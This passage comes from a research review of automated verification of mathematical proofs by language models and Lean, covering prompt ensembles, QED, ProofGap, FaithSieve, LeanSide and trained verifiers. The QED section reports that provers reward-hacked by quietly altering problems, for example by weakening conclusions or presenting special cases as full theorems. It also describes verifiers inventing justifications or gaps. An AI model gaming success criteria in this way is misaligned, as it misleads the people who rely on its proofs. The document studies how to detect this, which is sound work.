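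The team then had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the actual error in each of 140 flawed proofs. One of the 12 resulting prompts, Justification Gap Finder, targets phrases such as "it is clear that" and inductions that the solver announces but never carries out. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's detector for smuggled premises relied on similar phrases and missed premises that came without them. Another prompt, Proof Repair, has the judge try to fix the proof and reject it if it needs concrete changes. The judge's habit of filling gaps is useful here because the repair shows what was missing. In one published case, the judge invented a justification under the ordinary prompt but found the incomplete case analysis under Proof Repair.

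At least one of the 12 prompts exposed the right error in all but a few of the 140 proofs. But the strictest prompt alone did so in only 108, and some prompts rejected many sound proofs, up to 37.3%. Rejecting a proof whenever any prompt flags an error would therefore be a bad rule. If 12 prompts each independently rejected 10% of sound proofs, together they would reject 72%.

A second search, for a better way to combine judgments, produced a method that uses 12 votes, five from a general grading prompt and one from each of seven specialized prompts. It accepts a proof if at least eight votes are in favor. One of the specialized prompts, Entailment Analysis, targets altered problems. The judge writes down what the problem requires, then what the proof proves, and looks for differences such as a missing case or a special case presented as the general result. This should expose a solution that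 replaces the problem's x ≥ 5 with x ≤ 5.

Voting raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on the ProofBench collection from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the frontier models. On another collection, which the team had partly used for tuning, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 14% of sound proofs and accepted 14% of flawed ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 5% of flawed ones.

The final set includes neither Justification Gap Finder nor Proof Repair, and two of its prompts explicitly allow gaps that are trivial to fill. The search evidently moved away from the strictest gap checks once false alarms were penalized. The collections do not label errors by type, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from catching omissions.

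### Dividing the work of verification

When Naik and colleagues merged their prompts into one long prompt, it did no better than an ordinary prompt. The developers of *QED*, a system of AI agents for writing proofs, had similarly found that a single verifier responsible for the problem statement, citations, structure and every step tended to miss critical faults. They report seeing this repeatedly but give no counts.

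They treat altered problems as a form of reward hacking, in which a model meets the success criterion without doing the task. Their provers changed quantifiers and assumptions, and sometimes weakened the conclusion or proved a special case and presented it as the whole theorem.

In QED's first stage of verification, the verifier compares the original problem, word by word, with the claim that the proof actually proves, and any discrepancy is an automatic failure. It then checks that the proof covers every part of the problem and that each cited theorem appears in its source as stated. The prover must also set out its argument as a tree of subgoals, which include the conditions of cited theorems, and the verifier checks that the proof resolves every one. This gives some omissions a visible position in the text, much as the placeholders did in AbsenceBench. Only proofs that pass this stage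 go on to a step-by-step check.

To stop provers from glossing over the hardest parts, QED requires them to tag every nontrivial original step and write it out in full detail. The verifier flags untagged difficult steps and tagged passages that contain words like "clearly".

With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs for research problems, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the 17 were independent, a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. The developers don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

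They tested the effect of removing components on only two problems. Without the tagging rule, the prover worked out an easy lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound. They did not test the system without the comparison of problem statements or with a single verifier, so they did not measure how much the comparison or the split verifier helps. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical computer science, has nevertheless adopted the two-stage design and added checks on assumptions and quantitative guarantees.

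### Steps as statements to prove

All these checks still depend on a language model's opinion of whether a step follows. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *ProofGap*, instead turn the steps of textbook solutions into small formal statements for a prover. Each statement has the form

Γ ⊢ g,

where g is the new claim and Γ lists the assumptions and earlier claims available at that point. The prover has to derive g from Γ in Lean. Each claim then joins Γ for the following steps whether or not the prover succeeded, so one failure does not affect the rest. Solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis produced 26,116 of these proof obligations, nearly nine per exercise.

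Some omissions lead to obligations that no prover can prove. If a solution to the algebra problem drops the condition x ≥ 5 and gives both 2 and 9 as answers, the last obligation is to prove that both numbers meet all the requirements, including 2 ≥ 5. The false minimum of (x + 1/x) + (x + 4/x) also leads to an obligation that can't be proved.

But a strong prover can hide other omissions. It passes the skipped justification, as it would when checking a planted error, and it can make up for the search through whole numbers by solving the quadratic itself. The claim is true in both cases, so the prover supplies the missing reasoning, as a lenient judge would.

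A prover's failure to find a proof doesn't establish a gap either. Every ProofGap obligation has a reference proof that Lean accepts, so whenever a prover fails on the benchmark, it has missed a proof that exists. On a sample of 280 obligations, with up to eight attempts at each, general models did much better than specialized provers.

| Prover | Single obligations proved | Complete exercises proved |
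|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Goedel-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

If a developer treated every unproved obligation as a gap, even the best of these provers would raise a false alarm on about 12% of sound steps. If each solution had nine obligations and failures were independent, 69% of sound solutions would receive at least one false alarm. Xie and colleagues say the benchmark does not test whether invalid steps are detected.

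Difficulty also varies by topic. On the full set, the specialized provers did worst on integrals that depend on a parameter, proving only 18% to 20% of the obligations. These arguments often swap a limit and an integral, and solvers commonly leave a condition unchecked when they do this. A failed proof is therefore least informative on one of the topics where this check would be most useful.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles failed Lean proof attempts more cautiously. It breaks each step of a proof into smaller moves, picks out suspicious ones and writes obligations suited to the type of move. When a proof splits into cases, for example, the obligation is that the cases cover every possibility. The Claude Sonnet 4 proof with a missing case in *Hard2Verify* should fail such a check. A Lean result counts against a claim only if it confirms the claim's negation or a counterexample,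 while a failed proof attempt is inconclusive. This prevents many false alarms, but it also means that a Lean result never counts against a true claim that lacks a justification.

GPT-5.4 gave the correct first-error label (exact accuracy) for 72.3% of 350 olympiad-style proofs by itself and 81.4% with FaithSieve. Its accuracy on the simpler question of whether a proof was sound rose from 88.3% to 93.7%. When the system judged whole steps instead of small moves, exact accuracy fell to 60.9%, well below GPT-5.4's result alone. The researchers do not break down the results by type of error, and GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote all the proofs.

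Neither system warns about a true claim that needed more explanation. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents one that does, built for an undergraduate linear algebra course. It has a library of small theorems, some of which match the steps that the course's marking rubric expects students to show. If the Lean prover needs more than one of these rubric theorems to verify a student's step, the system accepts the step but adds a "large-jump" warning. The system therefore distinguishes gaps from errors, using a definition that a program can apply. But the definition depends on a rubric for each problem, and nobody has one for an open research question.

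LeanSide also raised many false alarms. Of 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct, it marked 11 as containing an error and another four as incomplete. Guo and colleagues used fast models to keep the system responsive, and they expect stronger provers to reduce the false alarms.

### When Lean proves something else

A complete Lean proof has no leaps, because Lean checks every inference. But Lean does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. If someone enters the algebra problem with x ≤ 5, Lean will accept a proof that the answer is 2.

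*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Formally, some x in the set K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Reversing the quantifiers gives a trivial statement: for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which holds because x can equal y. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. A third version omits the hypothesis that K is nonempty and is false, since an empty set has no maximum, so a prover would at least fail to prove it. Current translation systems accept all three versions as valid output.

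Even a word-by-word comparison could miss the third version. Mathematicians take it for granted that K is nonempty, so the ordinary English sentence leaves that out.

Automated comparison of meanings is still unreliable, and the FormalRx model missed many of the natural translation errors in its tests. Reviewers in the project *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) therefore count a faithful statement as progress even without a proof, and they undo an unfaithful one even if Lean has accepted its proof.

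Formal verification can miss errors in a written argument even when the formal statement is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1 and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem but not the original argument.

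Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's formalization of its proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. A lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result uses m + 5. The Lean result is therefore weaker and does not certify the lemma. They do not claim that the lemma is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem itself.

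LeanSide's records give an idea of how often such repairs happen. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but for only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as omitting a transpose, and the Lean statement would not compile until the model fixed it. The translation is therefore least reliable on the steps that the check is supposed to catch. (These were student proofs, so the rates may differ for proofs by models.)

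FaithSieve tries to filter out unfaithful translations before it uses Lean's results. A language model scores how well the translation preserves the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning, and the system combines these scores as

S = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol.

A translation that loses one of two premises but is otherwise perfect has S_prem = 0.5, which gives a total score of about 0.71. If the score is too low, the system revises the translation or ignores Lean's result. When Wang and colleagues relaxed this filter, exact accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4's accuracy without Lean.

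Faithful translation doesn't catch misread problems either. If a solver reads x ≥ 5 as x ≤ 5, a faithful translation of the solution preserves the mistake, and the verifier still has to compare the translation with the question.

### Verifiers trained on graded proofs

Training on expert judgments is another way to teach a verifier which omissions matter. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts grade model-written proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0. If an expert gives a proof the grade s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward for the grade is

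R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can still earn this reward if it correctly gives a flawed proof 0 but justifies the grade with a gap that isn't there. The team therefore trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported problems exist and support the grade, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 by the meta-verifier's own scoring, with no loss of grading accuracy.

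The grades group gaps with other errors. A proof gets 0 if it fails to address the required problem, contains a fatal error or has severe omissions. It gets 0.5 for omitted details or minor errors. A proof that misreads the problem and one that is missing half its argument can therefore get the same grade, although the verifier's written analysis can show the difference.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has more detailed labels for proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof to the end, listed the errors that a small correction or extra justification could fix, and marked the first fatal error. The team rejected labels that mark only the first error because that error is often trivial, and an annotator who stops there may never reach the flaw that invalidates the proof. The experts' labels separate repairable gaps from fatal ones, but group repairable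 gaps with slips in notation.

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, on about 2,000 annotated proofs and then tested it on 94 others.

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained with rewards for sound explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more annotated proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
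| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| With eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 63.2% | 80.0% |

Training on extra flawed proofs made the verifier reject too many sound ones, the usual tradeoff between missed faults and false alarms. The team therefore had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. This reverses the process of planting an error, because it turns a naturally flawed proof into a sound one. Adding the repaired proofs raised acceptance of sound proofs by almost 25 points and lowered rejection of flawed ones by less than three.

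### Whether general models make trained verifiers unnecessary

Specially trained step verifiers are arguably becoming redundant. QED and FaithSieve both use general models, Naik and colleagues improved small models with prompts alone, and general models proved more than twice as many ProofGap obligations as specialized provers. Even in the original ProcessBench comparison, o1-mini with only a prompt outscored the trained PRMs.

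The best evidence against this view comes from Kong and colleagues. On their full test set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% if it also had to explain the error adequately. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the sound proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones.

GPT-5.5 also misjudged gaps, both by accepting flawed proofs and by rejecting sound ones. Of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted, 74 had reasoning errors, a category that includes unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations. Another 25 had structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, and 11 had errors of strategy, which include misread problems. It rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about omissions that mathematicians conventionally allow. The total number of flawed proofs with each type of error is not available, so these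 counts don't show which type it was most likely to miss.

Across 11 models and 31 doctoral-level problems, proof-writing ability had a rank correlation of 0.78 with rejecting flawed proofs but −0.49 with accepting sound ones. Greater capability may therefore help a model find errors without helping it judge which omissions are acceptable.

The trained verifier did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, but it had eight passes at each proof, and its training included expert annotations of other proofs from the same benchmark. With one pass, it rejected slightly fewer flawed proofs than GPT-5.5 (77.0% against 80.0%) and accepted many more sound ones (81.4% against 63.2%). Its main advantage with one pass was a standard of rigor closer to the experts'. A general model could plausibly learn that standard from better instructions, though the experiment didn't try this.

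The comparison also supports only one kind of training, in which the verifier learns from complete expert assessments of natural proofs. The study didn't include a verifier trained on planted one-step errors. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest general models, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. But OSVerify found a flaw in a GPT-6 Pro proof, so a second kind of reviewer was still needed in at least that case.
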